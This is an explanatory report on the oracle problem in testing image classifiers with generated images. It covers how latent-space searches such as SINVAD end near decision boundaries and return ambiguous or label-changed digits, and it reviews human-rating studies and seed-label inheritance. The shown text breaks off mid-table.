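# Label ambiguity and the oracle problem for test images found by latent-space search

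## What is the oracle problem for generated images?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Developers test a classifier on pictures that people have already labelled. Because labelled pictures are limited, researchers in software testing also generate new pictures with a generative model (a neural network that produces images) and search its output for ones that the classifier gets wrong. The oracle problem is that nobody has labelled these new pictures, so the tester has not been given the right answers.

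Suppose a search program starts from a handwritten 9 and alters the picture a little at a time until the classifier's output changes to 4, then reports a classifier failure. Twenty people look at the final picture. Ten call it a 9, nine call it a 4, and one can't make out a digit. Did the classifier make a mistake?

The votes are invented, but searches do produce images like this one. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) showed an image from such a search and said it was unclear whether it was a 4 or a 9, though this was their own impression and they report no votes on it. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 116,715 answers from 246 participants on 19,943 generated digits, which they had deliberately steered towards the boundary between two digits. They counted an image as a success if the two intended digits together received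 at least 80% of the answers and the less popular one received at least 10%. The pair 4 and 9 was among the most successful, with over 35% of its images meeting these criteria. Each image received only about six answers, so a single vote for the less popular digit was enough to reach 10%, and some of the successful images show little disagreement.

### The missing oracle

In software testing, an oracle is the source of the correct output that a tester compares a result with. For ordinary software, the developer provides it, for example by specifying that a square-root function must return 3 when its input is 9. In machine learning, the labels in the dataset are the oracle. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, observe that one could argue there is no oracle problem while developers use only inputs from the dataset. The problem returns when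 the classifier is given an input from outside it.

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) defines the oracle formally. Let X be the set of all possible images of a given size, and Y the list of classes. The oracle is a function O that assigns to every image x in X its correct class O(x) in Y. Training produces a classifier that approximates O.

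The classifier outputs one score per class. Its last layer is typically a softmax, a function that puts every score between 0 and 1 and makes them add up to 1, which is why people tend to read the scores as confidences. The predicted class, pred(x), is the one with the highest score. A test on image x fails when

pred(x) ≠ O(x).

Nobody can evaluate the right-hand side. As Dunn and colleagues note, a developer who had O would not have needed to train an approximation of it, and paying people to label every candidate image is too expensive. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also takes perfect human perception as the ideal oracle. As a practical substitute, it counts a new image as passing if the classifier gives it the same class as some correctly labelled image close enough to it.

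Testers who generate images lean on a version of that substitute. They begin with a seed, an image or latent vector whose label they know or assume, make a change that they take to be harmless, and suppose that the label has survived. The class that they treat as correct is the expected label; call it e. So what the search program actually detects is

pred(x) ≠ e,

and this is all that a reported failure amounts to. The two conditions are sure to agree only if O(x) is still e. If the 9 has turned into a 4 along the way, the classifier's output of 4 is correct, and the program reports a failure anyway. The opposite slip is possible too: the picture has become a 4, the classifier still outputs 9, and a real error goes unreported.

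Some testers don't use an expected label. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) count a fault whenever the prediction on the altered image differs from the prediction on the seed. In a second setting, they count a fault whenever two classifiers disagree about the same image. They treat a changed prediction as a sign that the classifier is unstable under small changes, not as a definitive semantic error. This weaker claim doesn't avoid the oracle problem, because a classifier should change its output when a 9 becomes a 4. Whether the instability is a defect still depends on what the altered image shows.

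The seed's own label may also be unreliable. Liem and Panichella looked at ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard benchmark has 1,000 classes, and found that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "tub" and "bathtub". They ran four well-known classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs. For 2,269 of them (4.5%), none of the four had the official label among its five highest-scoring classes. They treated these photographs as places to look for bad labels, which is about right, because four classifiers can also share a weakness.

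### Generators and the search loop

Most possible images show nothing recognizable. A picture from MNIST, the standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, and setting those 784 pixels at random produces something like static. A generative model offers a better space to search. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image that resembles its training data, and the latent space is the set of all such vectors. Kang and colleagues used vectors of 400 numbers for MNIST. Their search on raw pixels produced a picture without any global structure, while the same kind of search in the latent space produced something that looked like a digit.

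Three families of generator recur in this work.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has two networks, an encoder that maps an image to a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that vector. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt image and pulls the latent vectors towards a simple distribution, usually a normal one, which keeps the latent space smooth. Because a VAE has an encoder, a tester can start from a real image with a known label.

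A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) also consists of two networks, but they compete. The generator learns to turn random vectors into realistic images, while the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. With a GAN, a tester usually starts from a random vector, so the seed does not come from a labelled photograph. A conditional GAN takes the desired class as a second input, and the tester uses that class as the expected label.

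A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds noise to real images step by step until almost nothing else is left, and the network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of it. A class or text prompt often guides this process and again supplies the expected label. Many recent versions save computation by running the process in the latent space of an autoencoder (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*).

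The search itself looks much the same whichever generator sits inside it. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built one loop for all three:

1. **Perturb.** The program adds random noise to the seed's latent vector z, giving z′ = z + δ·ε, where each component of ε comes from a standard normal distribution and δ sets the step size. It makes 25 such variants.
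2. **Decode.** The generator turns each vector into an image.
3. **Classify.** The classifier under test scores each image.
4. **Select.** The program keeps the 10 vectors whose images come closest to a misclassification, recombines and perturbs them to refill the population, and goes back to step 2.

If a round brings no improvement, the step size doubles. The loop ends after 250 rounds or at the first image whose predicted class differs from the expected label, whichever comes first.

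No person checks the images during this loop. The classifier doesn't flag meaningless images either, since, as Duan and colleagues point out, a neural network will classify any input of the right format without crashing. Any check therefore has to come afterwards. Maryam and colleagues illustrate the need for one with three images that the loop counts as misclassified. People recognise the expected 9 in one and a different digit in another, and the third is not a digit.

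### Four things a reported failure can be

Their account leaves out the case at the start of this section, where people disagree about the label. We can cover it by replacing the single answer O(x) with a distribution of votes q(y|x), the share of people who would give image x the label y. Here y can be any class in the task or "none of these". The table gives one invented vote split for each possible outcome when the expected label is 9 and the classifier outputs 4.

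| Outcome | Votes for 9 | Votes for 4 | Votes for another digit | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | 95% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Label-changed image | 4% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| Ambiguous image | 50% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| Invalid image | 5% | 4% | 6% | 85% |

With a genuine failure, people clearly see the expected label and the classifier does not output it. With a label-changed image, people clearly see some other class, and in this example the classifier agrees with them. (It needn't. If nearly everyone saw a 7, both the expected label and the prediction would be wrong. That is a real error by the classifier, but a tester who checks only whether the 9 survived will file it with the label-changed images.)

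Ambiguous and invalid images don't fit the formal setup, because the function O assigns exactly one class to every image in X, including static. An image that people split 50 to 45 on has no obvious single class, and an image that shows no digit fits none of the available classes. For these images, "pred(x) ≠ O(x)" is neither true nor false until someone decides what O(x) should be.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines ambiguity in a way that allows several right answers. It writes P(c|x) for the probability that x belongs to class c in the task's underlying ground truth, and calls x truly ambiguous if P(c|x) is above zero for more than one class. Ambiguity is then a property of the image and the task, and doesn't depend on the classifier. In simple domains, which people know perfectly, the paper equates true ambiguity with human ambiguity,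 which justifies using votes to measure it. But a threshold of zero doesn't work for votes, because one misclick in a hundred would make a plain 9 ambiguous. Anyone who works with votes has to choose a higher threshold, which the mathematics doesn't determine and the word "clearly" in the descriptions above leaves unspecified.

A classifier's softmax scores can't reliably replace human judgments of whether an image is ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues ranked the 10,000 MNIST test images by how evenly a classifier's scores were spread over the classes, then inspected the top 300 by hand. They picked out only 18 as potentially ambiguous. The others included invalid images and ordinary digits that the classifier failed to classify confidently. They acknowledge that the selection was subjective, but 18 out of 300 is low enough that the conclusion would hold even if other people disagreed about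 many of the images.

These distinctions affect which images a developer should add to the training data. Weiss and colleagues argue that adding misclassified but unambiguous images will improve the classifier, whereas adding ambiguous ones may not. Adding label-changed images under their expected label harms the classifier by training it, for example, to label a clear 4 as a 9.

### Validity and realism

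Researchers often first ask whether a generated image is valid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which "a human can confidently assign a label" from the task's own domain. A photograph of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will label it as an animal.

Under this definition, the 4-or-9 picture is not valid if a viewer hesitates between the two digits, because that viewer cannot confidently assign either. It is unclear from the wording whether the picture is valid when viewers disagree but each is confident. A survey can easily count the same picture as valid. Riccio and Tonella themselves counted two raters as agreeing that an image was valid when both chose any class within the domain, so one vote for 4 and one for 9 would make the image valid. A high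 validity rate is therefore compatible with considerable ambiguity, and even with every label having changed, because a clear 4 is still a valid digit.

Other papers use "ambiguous" and "invalid" even more loosely. Weiss and colleagues reserve "invalid" for inputs with no true label, and note that other researchers apply it to images that merely differ from the training data, even when the class is obvious. Weissl and colleagues let raters answer "Unsure" and report the share of such answers as an ambiguity score, but they add that a high score may mean that the images lie outside the valid domain, so the score does not separate ambiguity from invalidity. The rest of this report uses "ambiguous" only for images that fit the task and "invalid" for those that don't.

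An image's realism is separate from whether it has a clear label. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that anyone would still recognise as an animal, and their definition counts it as valid. Weissl and colleagues, who include Riccio, are stricter and call recognisable but cartoon-like images arguably not valid as test inputs. They have a point if the classifier will only ever receive photographs, because an error on a cartoon may then never matter in use. It is still an error, because people know what the cartoon shows and can give it a correct label, which they can't do for an ambiguous digit even in flawless handwriting. In the survey by Weissl and colleagues, raters scored each image's realism from 1 to 5 and answered separately whether it showed the class in question.

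## Why does latent-space search produce images between two classes?

A search for misclassified images stops when the classifier's output changes, so it ends near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's top two classes are tied. If the classifier is accurate, its boundary between 4 and 9 lies close to the images that people also struggle to label as one or the other. We should therefore expect a search that works properly to return images whose labels people disagree on, even if nothing is wrong with the generator.

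### What the search programs minimise

SINVAD is the search method from the 2020 paper of that name. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, describe it in more detail and try its images on people. The program starts from a real test image x₀ and gives each candidate image x a score, its fitness, which it tries to make as small as possible:

f(x) = ∞ if pred(x) = pred(x₀)

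f(x) = |E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise.

E is the VAE's encoder, so the second line is the distance between the candidate and the seed in latent space. A candidate that the classifier still puts in the seed's class has no value, however close it is to the seed. Among the remaining candidates, the closest one ranks highest.

SINVAD minimises this score with a genetic algorithm, which follows the same loop of perturbing, decoding, classifying and selecting as the benchmark in the previous section. Each member of the starting population is the seed's latent vector plus noise from a standard normal distribution. The algorithm makes each new candidate by joining the front of one of the ten best vectors to the back of another, adding noise, and resetting randomly chosen numbers to the seed's values. If the best score has not improved, it cuts the size of the noise by 30%. It runs for a fixed number of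 generations and returns the best image.

Every image that keeps its class gets the same infinite score, so the score can't guide the search towards another class. This makes the wide scatter of the starting population important. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 400 dimensions moves a vector by about √400 = 20, so some candidates can land in other classes immediately. The search then works back from there towards the seed.

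It can't stop improving until it reaches the boundary. Suppose the best image so far lies well inside the new class's territory. Move its latent vector slightly towards the seed, and the classifier still outputs the new class, but the distance is smaller, so the moved image scores better. The same improvement is available again and again until one more step would restore the original class. (This takes for granted that encoding a decoded image gives back roughly the same vector.)

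To check where the search ends, Kang and colleagues measured the gap between the classifier's two highest class probabilities. The gap averaged 0.064 for SINVAD's MNIST images and 0.996 for ordinary test images. If two classes share nearly all the probability, a gap of 0.064 means one gets about 53% and the other 47%. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the gap was 0.133 for SINVAD's images and 0.919 for ordinary ones. For ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the gaps were 0.042 and 0.195, because the classifier often gave its top two classes similar probabilities even on real photographs.

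The benchmark by Maryam and colleagues uses a different score. With σ for the softmax scores and e for the expected label, it is

fitness(x) = σₑ(x) − max σᵢ(x), with the maximum taken over all classes i other than e.

A clear, correctly classified digit has a fitness near 1. Fitness is 0 at the decision boundary, and below 0 the classifier outputs another class. Unlike SINVAD's score, this one falls gradually towards the boundary, so the search can start at the seed and work outwards. The loop keeps its ten survivors in the population, so the best score can only improve or stall. The step size doubles after a stall and returns to its starting value after an improvement. That starting value is either a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of the range of values in the generator's latent vectors. With steps this small, the search crosses zero by very little, and the loop stops at the first negative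 value without looking for an image that people would find clearer.

Both programs tend to stop just past the boundary, but the benchmark sometimes overshoots. After a big jump, SINVAD keeps pulling the image back, and it shrinks its noise when progress stalls. The benchmark enlarges its step when progress stalls (ten stalls in a row make it 1,024 times as large) and returns the first image that crosses the boundary. If several cross in the same round, it returns the one with the lowest fitness, which is the one the classifier gets "wrong" most confidently.

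### A one-dimensional example

Picture a straight line through latent space, with position z. The images on it turn gradually from a clear A at z = −2 into a clear B at z = +2. Let the share of people who say A be

h(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(4z)).

At the seed, z = −2, 99.97% of people say A, and at z = 0 they split evenly between A and B. Along the same line, a good classifier switches from A to B at z = −0.25, close to where people do, while a poor one switches much too early, at z = −1.

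| Where the search stops | z | People who say A | What the reported failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the poor classifier's boundary | −1 | 98% | A genuine failure |
| Just past the good classifier's boundary | −0.25 | 73% | An ambiguous image |
| Well past the good classifier's boundary | +0.75 | 5% | A label-changed image |

The search program reports the same thing in all three rows, an image of an A that the classifier calls B.

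Suppose "clearly" means that at least 95% of people agree. The share who say A drops to 95% at z ≈ −0.74. For the poor classifier, every image between −1 and −0.74 is a genuine failure. For the good classifier there isn't a single one on the whole line, because to the left of −0.25 it is right and to the right of −0.25 people are no longer sure. A cleverer search wouldn't help. (A survey that goes by simple majority would still count the 73% image as a failure, so the threshold matters a lot here.)

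The direction of the search also matters. If the boundary is at +1, the classifier labels too many images A. A search that starts from A then ends at an image that only 2% of people call an A, and the classifier is right to label it B. The real errors are the images between +0.74 and +1, which people clearly see as B but the classifier labels A. The search does not report them because the prediction still matches the expected label. A search from a clear B at +2 would find them as soon as it crossed the boundary.

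Improving a classifier moves its boundary towards the images that people disagree about, which removes the genuine failures first. The contested images remain, because even a perfect classifier has to switch from A to B somewhere. A larger share of a better classifier's reported failures should therefore be contested. The number of reported failures does not have to fall. With the larger starting step and a VAE, Maryam and colleagues got a "misclassified" image from each of 99 usable seeds, for an MNIST classifier with a reported accuracy of 99.46%.

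### Stronger and weaker classifiers

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) reports an experiment with DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar images, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing made of smooth curves and moves the curves' control points, rather than searching a latent space, so the result still looks like pen strokes. It measures closeness to the boundary by the same difference in confidence that the benchmark uses as its fitness.

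They trained two versions of one MNIST classifier on the same data. The strong version reached 99.11% accuracy, and the weak one, which had a badly chosen learning rate, reached 84.34%. For each version, they took 90 images it misclassified and asked crowd workers which digit each image showed and how confident they were, from −2 (not at all) to 2 (very).

People misread 21 of the 90 images for the strong classifier and 8 of 90 for the weak one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). Riccio and Tonella call the misread images invalid, but the workers had to pick a digit from 0 to 9, so the count includes both label-changed images and unreadable ones. The difference in confidence may be more informative. Even when people read the seed's digit correctly, their average confidence was 0.46 for the strong classifier's failures and 1.52 for the weak one's. In a separate survey,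 pairs of raters judged which of two failures was easier to recognise. Both chose the weak classifier's image 77 times and the strong classifier's 4 times, and they disagreed 19 times.

This matches the pattern that the one-dimensional example predicts, but in a milder form. People still read 69 of the strong classifier's 90 failures as the seed's digit, whereas in the example the strong classifier would have no clear failures. Only one person saw each image in the digit-reading survey, so we can't tell how many of the 69 a larger group would have disagreed about. There were also only two classifiers, and one was deliberately bad.

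Riccio and Tonella found the same thing in a test that did not rely on human raters. They also tested two versions of a self-driving car's lane-keeping system in a simulator, using American road-design guidelines to decide whether a road was valid. Of the 142 roads on which the better version left its lane, 1 met the guidelines, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse version. They treat this as a good result, because a system that starts to fail only on inputs it was never meant to handle has passed the test. On that view, a large number of contested digits is evidence of a strong classifier, and is misleading only if someone counts them as errors.

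### Why changes to pixels can leave the digit alone

Crossing the boundary does not always produce a contested image. Adversarial examples, for instance, have a slight, carefully chosen disturbance that makes a classifier fail while people notice little or nothing. They come from searching pixels directly.

In a classifier whose margin for the right class is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, a 1% change to one pixel might lower the margin by at most 0.002. But if every pixel changes by 1% in whichever direction lowers the margin, the total drop can reach about 1.57, enough to take a margin of 1 well below zero. A person would still see the same digit with a little grain. Real networks are not weighted sums, but small changes add up in much the same way.

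A VAE's decoder makes that route hard to take, mainly because it learned from pictures of digits. Changing its input alters many pixels together, in ways that resemble how the training digits differ from one another. It has had little training in producing a 9 with a precise pattern of grain. To get from 9 to 4, the search has to open the loop of the 9, which people notice. The size of the search space matters less, since SINVAD's 400 latent numbers are not so many fewer than 784 pixels.

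Kang and colleagues argue that a search over all possible pixels can exploit the inner workings of the network without changing what the image means, whereas a search over realistic images can confuse the network only by producing an image that is itself confusing. They add the condition that the network performs well enough on realistic images, as the good classifier in the example above does. Without this condition, the search can also find clear images that the network gets wrong.

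Their results for particular pairs of digits fit this, because the search succeeded more often when the digits looked alike. In one experiment they accepted an image only if the classifier gave it a chosen class, and they made 1,000 attempts for each ordered pair of digits. Between 4 and 9, the search succeeded 940 times in one direction and 975 in the other. Between 6 and 7, which few people would confuse, it succeeded 375 and 166 times.

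Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus, which moves pen strokes, with DLFuzz, which alters pixels. They measured how far the misclassified images lay from a standard printed version of the digit. With DeepJanus, the average distance was 10.60 for the strong classifier and 10.33 for the weak one, a small but consistent difference over ten runs. With DLFuzz, the averages were 9.89 and 9.98, which is no reliable difference. So the strong classifier's extra accuracy moved its failures further from the standard digit only with DeepJanus. Riccio and Tonella thought the DLFuzz images looked like blurred, noisy copies of the originals.

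### What people saw in SINVAD's images

Kang and colleagues tested the contrast between pixels and latent space on people. Theirs is the largest study used in this section of whether images from a latent-space search confuse human viewers as well as the classifier. They used MNIST and EMNIST, a matching collection of handwritten letters, and left out clothing because a cross between a sneaker and a T-shirt is hard to imagine.

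The experiment used 100 seed images from each dataset. SINVAD turned each seed into an image on the classifier's decision boundary between the seed's own class (the source) and the other of the top two classes (the target). Two pixel-based attacks then produced images from the same seed on the boundary between the same two classes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts the pixels by a uniform small amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a very small change that puts the image on the boundary. Including the seeds, this made 400 images per dataset.

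About 300 people per dataset, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each rated 33 images: ten from each method and three real ones, which served as a check that they had understood the task. Each generated image received about 30 ratings and each real one about ten. The raters saw one image at a time and said how much it resembled the source class and how much it resembled the target class, both on a scale from 1 to 5. From each pair of answers Kang and colleagues computed

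confusion score = 5 − |target score − source score|.

If a rater gives an image the full 5 points for "7" and 1 point for "9", the confusion score is 1, the lowest possible. If the rater gives 3 points to each, the score is 5, the highest.

SINVAD's images had the highest confusion scores on both datasets, followed by FGSM's. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but not large. Cliff's delta, the probability that a random SINVAD score is higher than a random FGSM score minus the probability that it is lower, was 0.259 for MNIST and 0.297 for EMNIST. With ties split evenly, a SINVAD score would be higher in about 63% of MNIST pairs and 65% of EMNIST pairs. When Kang and colleagues compared the four images that shared a seed, SINVAD's was the most confusing in 55% of the MNIST comparisons and 58% of the EMNIST ones, where chance would give 25%. In some comparisons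 the real image was the most confusing, because a few of the real images were dubious to begin with.

Subtracting an image's target-class rating from its source-class rating gives a number near zero if the image leans toward neither class. This difference was closer to zero for SINVAD's images than for the pixel-based ones, which kept more of the seed's identity.

One weakness of the confusion score is that static also gets a high one. Static resembles neither class, so people rate it 1 for both, and the difference is zero. Kang and colleagues therefore added the two ratings and called the sum acceptability. They also recorded how long people took to answer.

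| Images | Sum of ratings, MNIST | Sum of ratings, EMNIST | Seconds per image, MNIST | Seconds per image, EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real test images | 6.24 | 6.44 | 6.13 | 6.64 |
| C&W | 6.24 | 6.49 | 6.69 | 6.93 |
| FGSM | 6.15 | 6.38 | 6.90 | 7.19 |
| SINVAD | 6.12 | 6.55 | 7.20 | 7.35 |

Static would score 2, and a perfectly clear digit would score 6 (5 + 1). SINVAD's averages did not differ significantly from those of real images, so most of its output can't have been meaningless. The response times agree with the confusion scores but add little. SINVAD's lead over FGSM was significant only for MNIST, where the effect was tiny (0.045).

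The score can also understate ambiguity, because it measures whether each rater hesitates, not whether raters disagree with each other. If half the raters are certain an image is a 4 and the other half are certain it is a 9, each gives one class 5 points and the other 1. Every confusion score is then 1, and the image counts as perfectly clear. The study may have missed ambiguity of this kind. Raters also couldn't report that the image looked like a third class, such as a 7, because the form named the two classes in advance.

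Kang and colleagues count it as a success when SINVAD's images confuse people. They wanted to show that SINVAD searches a space of realistic images, and an image that confuses people is evidence that the search could not fool the classifier just by manipulating individual pixels. As early as 2020, they described their target as images whose class is "unclear even to humans". That is a sensible goal for boundary testing, where a developer wants to see how the classifier behaves between two classes. But a tester who runs the same search to collect classifier errors has a problem, because the better SINVAD does by its makers' standard, the less often its images show that the classifier was wrong.

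### Where the argument stops working

The line from A to B crosses the classifier's boundary once, but in a space of 400 dimensions the boundary is a surface that can be close to the seed in some directions and far away in others. A classifier can be right on nearly all digits and still have a pocket of errors among images that anyone would read correctly. Researchers call an image from such a pocket an on-manifold adversarial example, where the "manifold" is the set of realistic images. SINVAD's objective favours the nearest crossing it can find, so it is well suited to finding these pockets if they exist. This may be why DeepJanus found so many readable failures for a classifier with 99% accuracy, and why people recognised the expected label in a good part of the benchmark's failures.

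*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes a class's outer borders with other classes from its internal borders around adversarial regions. The classifier's top two scores are equal at both kinds of border, so an objective built only from those scores can't separate the two.

A classifier's uncertainty is also a poor predictor of which images people will disagree about. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries*, Wei and colleagues generated digits with a diffusion model, using two objectives. One steered each image until a classifier gave two chosen digits equal probability. The other steered each image so that one classifier would confidently label it a 3, say, and another would confidently label it a 7. People's answers varied for more than half of the images. (In a sister paper on faces, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual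 Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), people's judgments of facial expressions also varied for most images.) But when Wei and colleagues ranked the digits by the spread of the classifier's scores and then by the spread of people's answers, the two rankings were almost unrelated. For a standard network called VGG, the correlation was 0.08, though it rose to 0.74 after further training on the human answers.

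The correlation of 0.08 probably overstates the mismatch between people and classifiers, because all these images came from near some classifier's boundary, and a correlation shrinks when the range of cases is narrow. Still, such a low correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that people and classifiers share one boundary. Searching near the classifier's boundary makes ambiguity more likely, but it doesn't show that any particular image is ambiguous.

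Latent space can also have gaps. A decoder turns any vector into an image, including vectors unlike any it was trained on, so an image halfway between two classes may belong to neither. The results for Mimicry, a tool built by Weißl and colleagues, show how much this depends on the data. Mimicry mixes the latent vector of a source image with one from the classifier's second most likely class, and adjusts the mixture until the two classes have nearly equal scores. About 20 people per dataset then ticked every class they recognised in each image.

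| Dataset | Source class recognised | Target class recognised | Some class of the task recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| ImageNet (ten animal classes) | 19% | 6% | 71% |

The MNIST results match the one-dimensional example, with people about as evenly split between the two classes as the classifier. On ImageNet, people mostly recognised neither of the classifier's two classes. Weißl and colleagues attribute this to the mixing, which can produce objects that nobody has seen before. On CIFAR-10, people saw the source class five times as often as the target, as if the classifier had switched too early. That classifier was only 81% accurate, while the MNIST one was above 90%, so it could be the poor classifier of the example. The generator or the dataset could equally explain the result. The survey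 included only ten Mimicry images per dataset, too few to make any of these percentages reliable.

The evidence for overshoot is less clear. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a larger starting step did more damage to labels, although longer steps should carry more images into the other class's region. They suggest that the class label or text prompt given to some of the generators, together with a cap on latent values, keeps the image from changing too much. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step length. The larger starting step was ten times the smaller, but the step doubles after every stall, so four stalls in a row take the smaller step past the larger starting value. With the VAE on MNIST, the smaller step also produced only 4 failures from 99 seeds, too few for a useful comparison.

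To avoid images on which the classifier is undecided, a tester might require a margin, counting a failure only if the classifier is confident in the wrong class. In the one-dimensional example, let the classifier's score for A be 1 / (1 + exp(k(z − b))), where b is its boundary and k is how sharply its scores change there. If the score for B must be at least 0.95, the search has to continue past the boundary by ln(19)/k, which is about 0.74 if the classifier's scores change as gradually as people's votes do (k = 4). For the good classifier, the share of people who still say A drops from 73% to about 13%, so an ambiguous image becomes close to a label-changed one. For the poor classifier, the share drops from 98% to 74%, so the margin makes a genuine failure ambiguous.

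If the scores change five times as sharply (k = 20), the margin hardly matters, and 60% of people still say A for the good classifier and 97% for the poor one. Trained networks may well be closer to this case, since the top two probabilities differed by 0.996 on average for ordinary MNIST digits. A margin screens out images on which the classifier is undecided, but it still lets through images on which the classifier is confident, whether the classifier is badly wrong about a clear 9 or the 9 has become a clear 4.

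## When does a generated image keep its seed's label?

In seed-label inheritance, testers treat the seed's label as still correct for the generated image. They reason, for example, that the seed was a 9, the search changed it only slightly, and small changes don't alter what a picture shows. Riccio and Tonella, describing how test generators in general get their expected labels, call this last claim about small changes an assumption.

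### The argument written out

Dunn and colleagues put the argument formally. Let t be a function that takes an image x and a parameter p, which describes a change, and returns the altered image t(x, p). A similarity constraint is a yes-or-no condition d on p such that, for every image x,

if d(p) holds, then O(t(x, p)) = O(x).

With a condition like this, the tester does not have to look at the new image. If d(p) holds and the classifier's output on t(x, p) differs from the seed's known label, the classifier is wrong.

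The logic is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether a given d has this property. That is a demanding requirement, because the property must hold for every seed, while d depends only on the change and not on the image being changed. A 4 with a wide-open top can be bent a good deal before anyone reads it as a 9, but a 4 whose uprights nearly touch can hardly be bent at all. A single limit for both has to be strict enough for the second.

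When a program alters pixels directly, t(x, p) is x + p, and d is a limit on the size of p. Testers usually measure size with either the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, or the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The images within the limit form a "ball" around the seed. Testers pick the limit ε by hand, small enough that people hardly notice the change. That is a good reason to believe the premise, because people who can't tell two images apart will give them the same label unless they were already unsure about the seed.

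### Small steps in latent space

This reason doesn't apply when the program uses a generator, because testers use generators to make visible changes. Dunn and colleagues add numbers to the outputs of a generator's internal layers, and their d limits the total size of those additions. This limit looks like the pixel constraint, but the additions change the features that people use to name an object. Dunn and colleagues alter only the first six of the generator's 18 layers, because early layers control high-level features such as the shape and position of objects.

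For a small latent step Δz, the image changes by roughly J·Δz, where the matrix J gives how strongly each pixel responds to each latent number. These responses can be large, and they can alter the features that separate two classes. For example, if one latent number controls the gap at the top of a 4, a short step along it can close the gap and make the digit look like a 9. A step of 0.1 can also change the image by different amounts in different generators, so Maryam and colleagues set their step sizes as fractions of each generator's own range.

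The premise that a generated image keeps its seed's label needs its own evidence in latent space. In an earlier study by Dunn and colleagues, people judged that about 80% of the generated tests had kept the label. By the researchers' own definition, a condition that fails for one image in five is not a similarity constraint. They consider 80% high enough to reveal faults, which is reasonable if someone then looks at the images. They note that a tighter limit would raise the figure but require more computation.

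The share of random changes that preserve the label is a poor guide to the images that a search returns, because a search looks for apparent failures. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 small random changes, and people judge that 950 of the resulting images kept their label. Suppose also that the classifier agrees with people on 98% of the images, whether or not the label changed. It gets 19 of the 950 wrong, and these are genuine failures. It also gets 49 of the other 50 right, but the program reports all 49 as failures because the prediction no longer matches the expected label. Only 19 of the 68 reported failures (28%) are genuine.

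### Turning a 4 into a 9 with twelve pixels

Pixel limits loose enough to allow visible changes don't guarantee that an image keeps its label either. For example, a 4 can be drawn on a 28 × 28 grid, with white as 1 and black as 0, using two uprights that are 2 pixels wide and 6 pixels apart. The right upright is 20 pixels tall and the left one 10, and a crossbar 2 pixels thick joins the foot of the left upright to the right one. Adding a white bar 6 pixels wide and 2 thick between the tops of the uprights changes 12 pixels and turns the 4 into a rather square 9.

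Compare this with two changes that leave a 4.

| Change to the 4 | Pixels changed | Largest change to a pixel (L∞) | L2 distance | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the top | 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Lighten the black background by 0.15 | 712 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Shift the digit one pixel to the right | 56 | 1 | 7.5 | 4 |

The 9 is closer to the original 4 in L2 distance than either of the harmlessly changed images, so any L2 limit that permits one of those images also permits the 9. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about images in general: a barely noticeable rotation can produce a large distance, and removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the distance is small.

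The L∞ norm does better here because a limit of 0.15 allows the grey background but not the white bar. With a limit of 0.4, however, a program can paint the bar mid-grey and dim the rest of the digit from 1 to 0.6, and many people would probably read the result as a 9.

### Images that change class inside the permitted ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues deliberately made images like this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), and call them invariance-based adversarial examples. Each altered image is within the permitted distance of its seed and gets the same output from the classifier, but people give it a different label. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

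The researchers started from 100 MNIST test digits. For each digit, their program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes and looked for the closest match. In one version, it copied only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter for the class, typically about 25 pixels. In another, it moved every pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also made examples by hand in an image editor, under the same limits.

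Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The attack succeeded on an image if at least 70% of its labels were the same new class.

| Images | Share that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|
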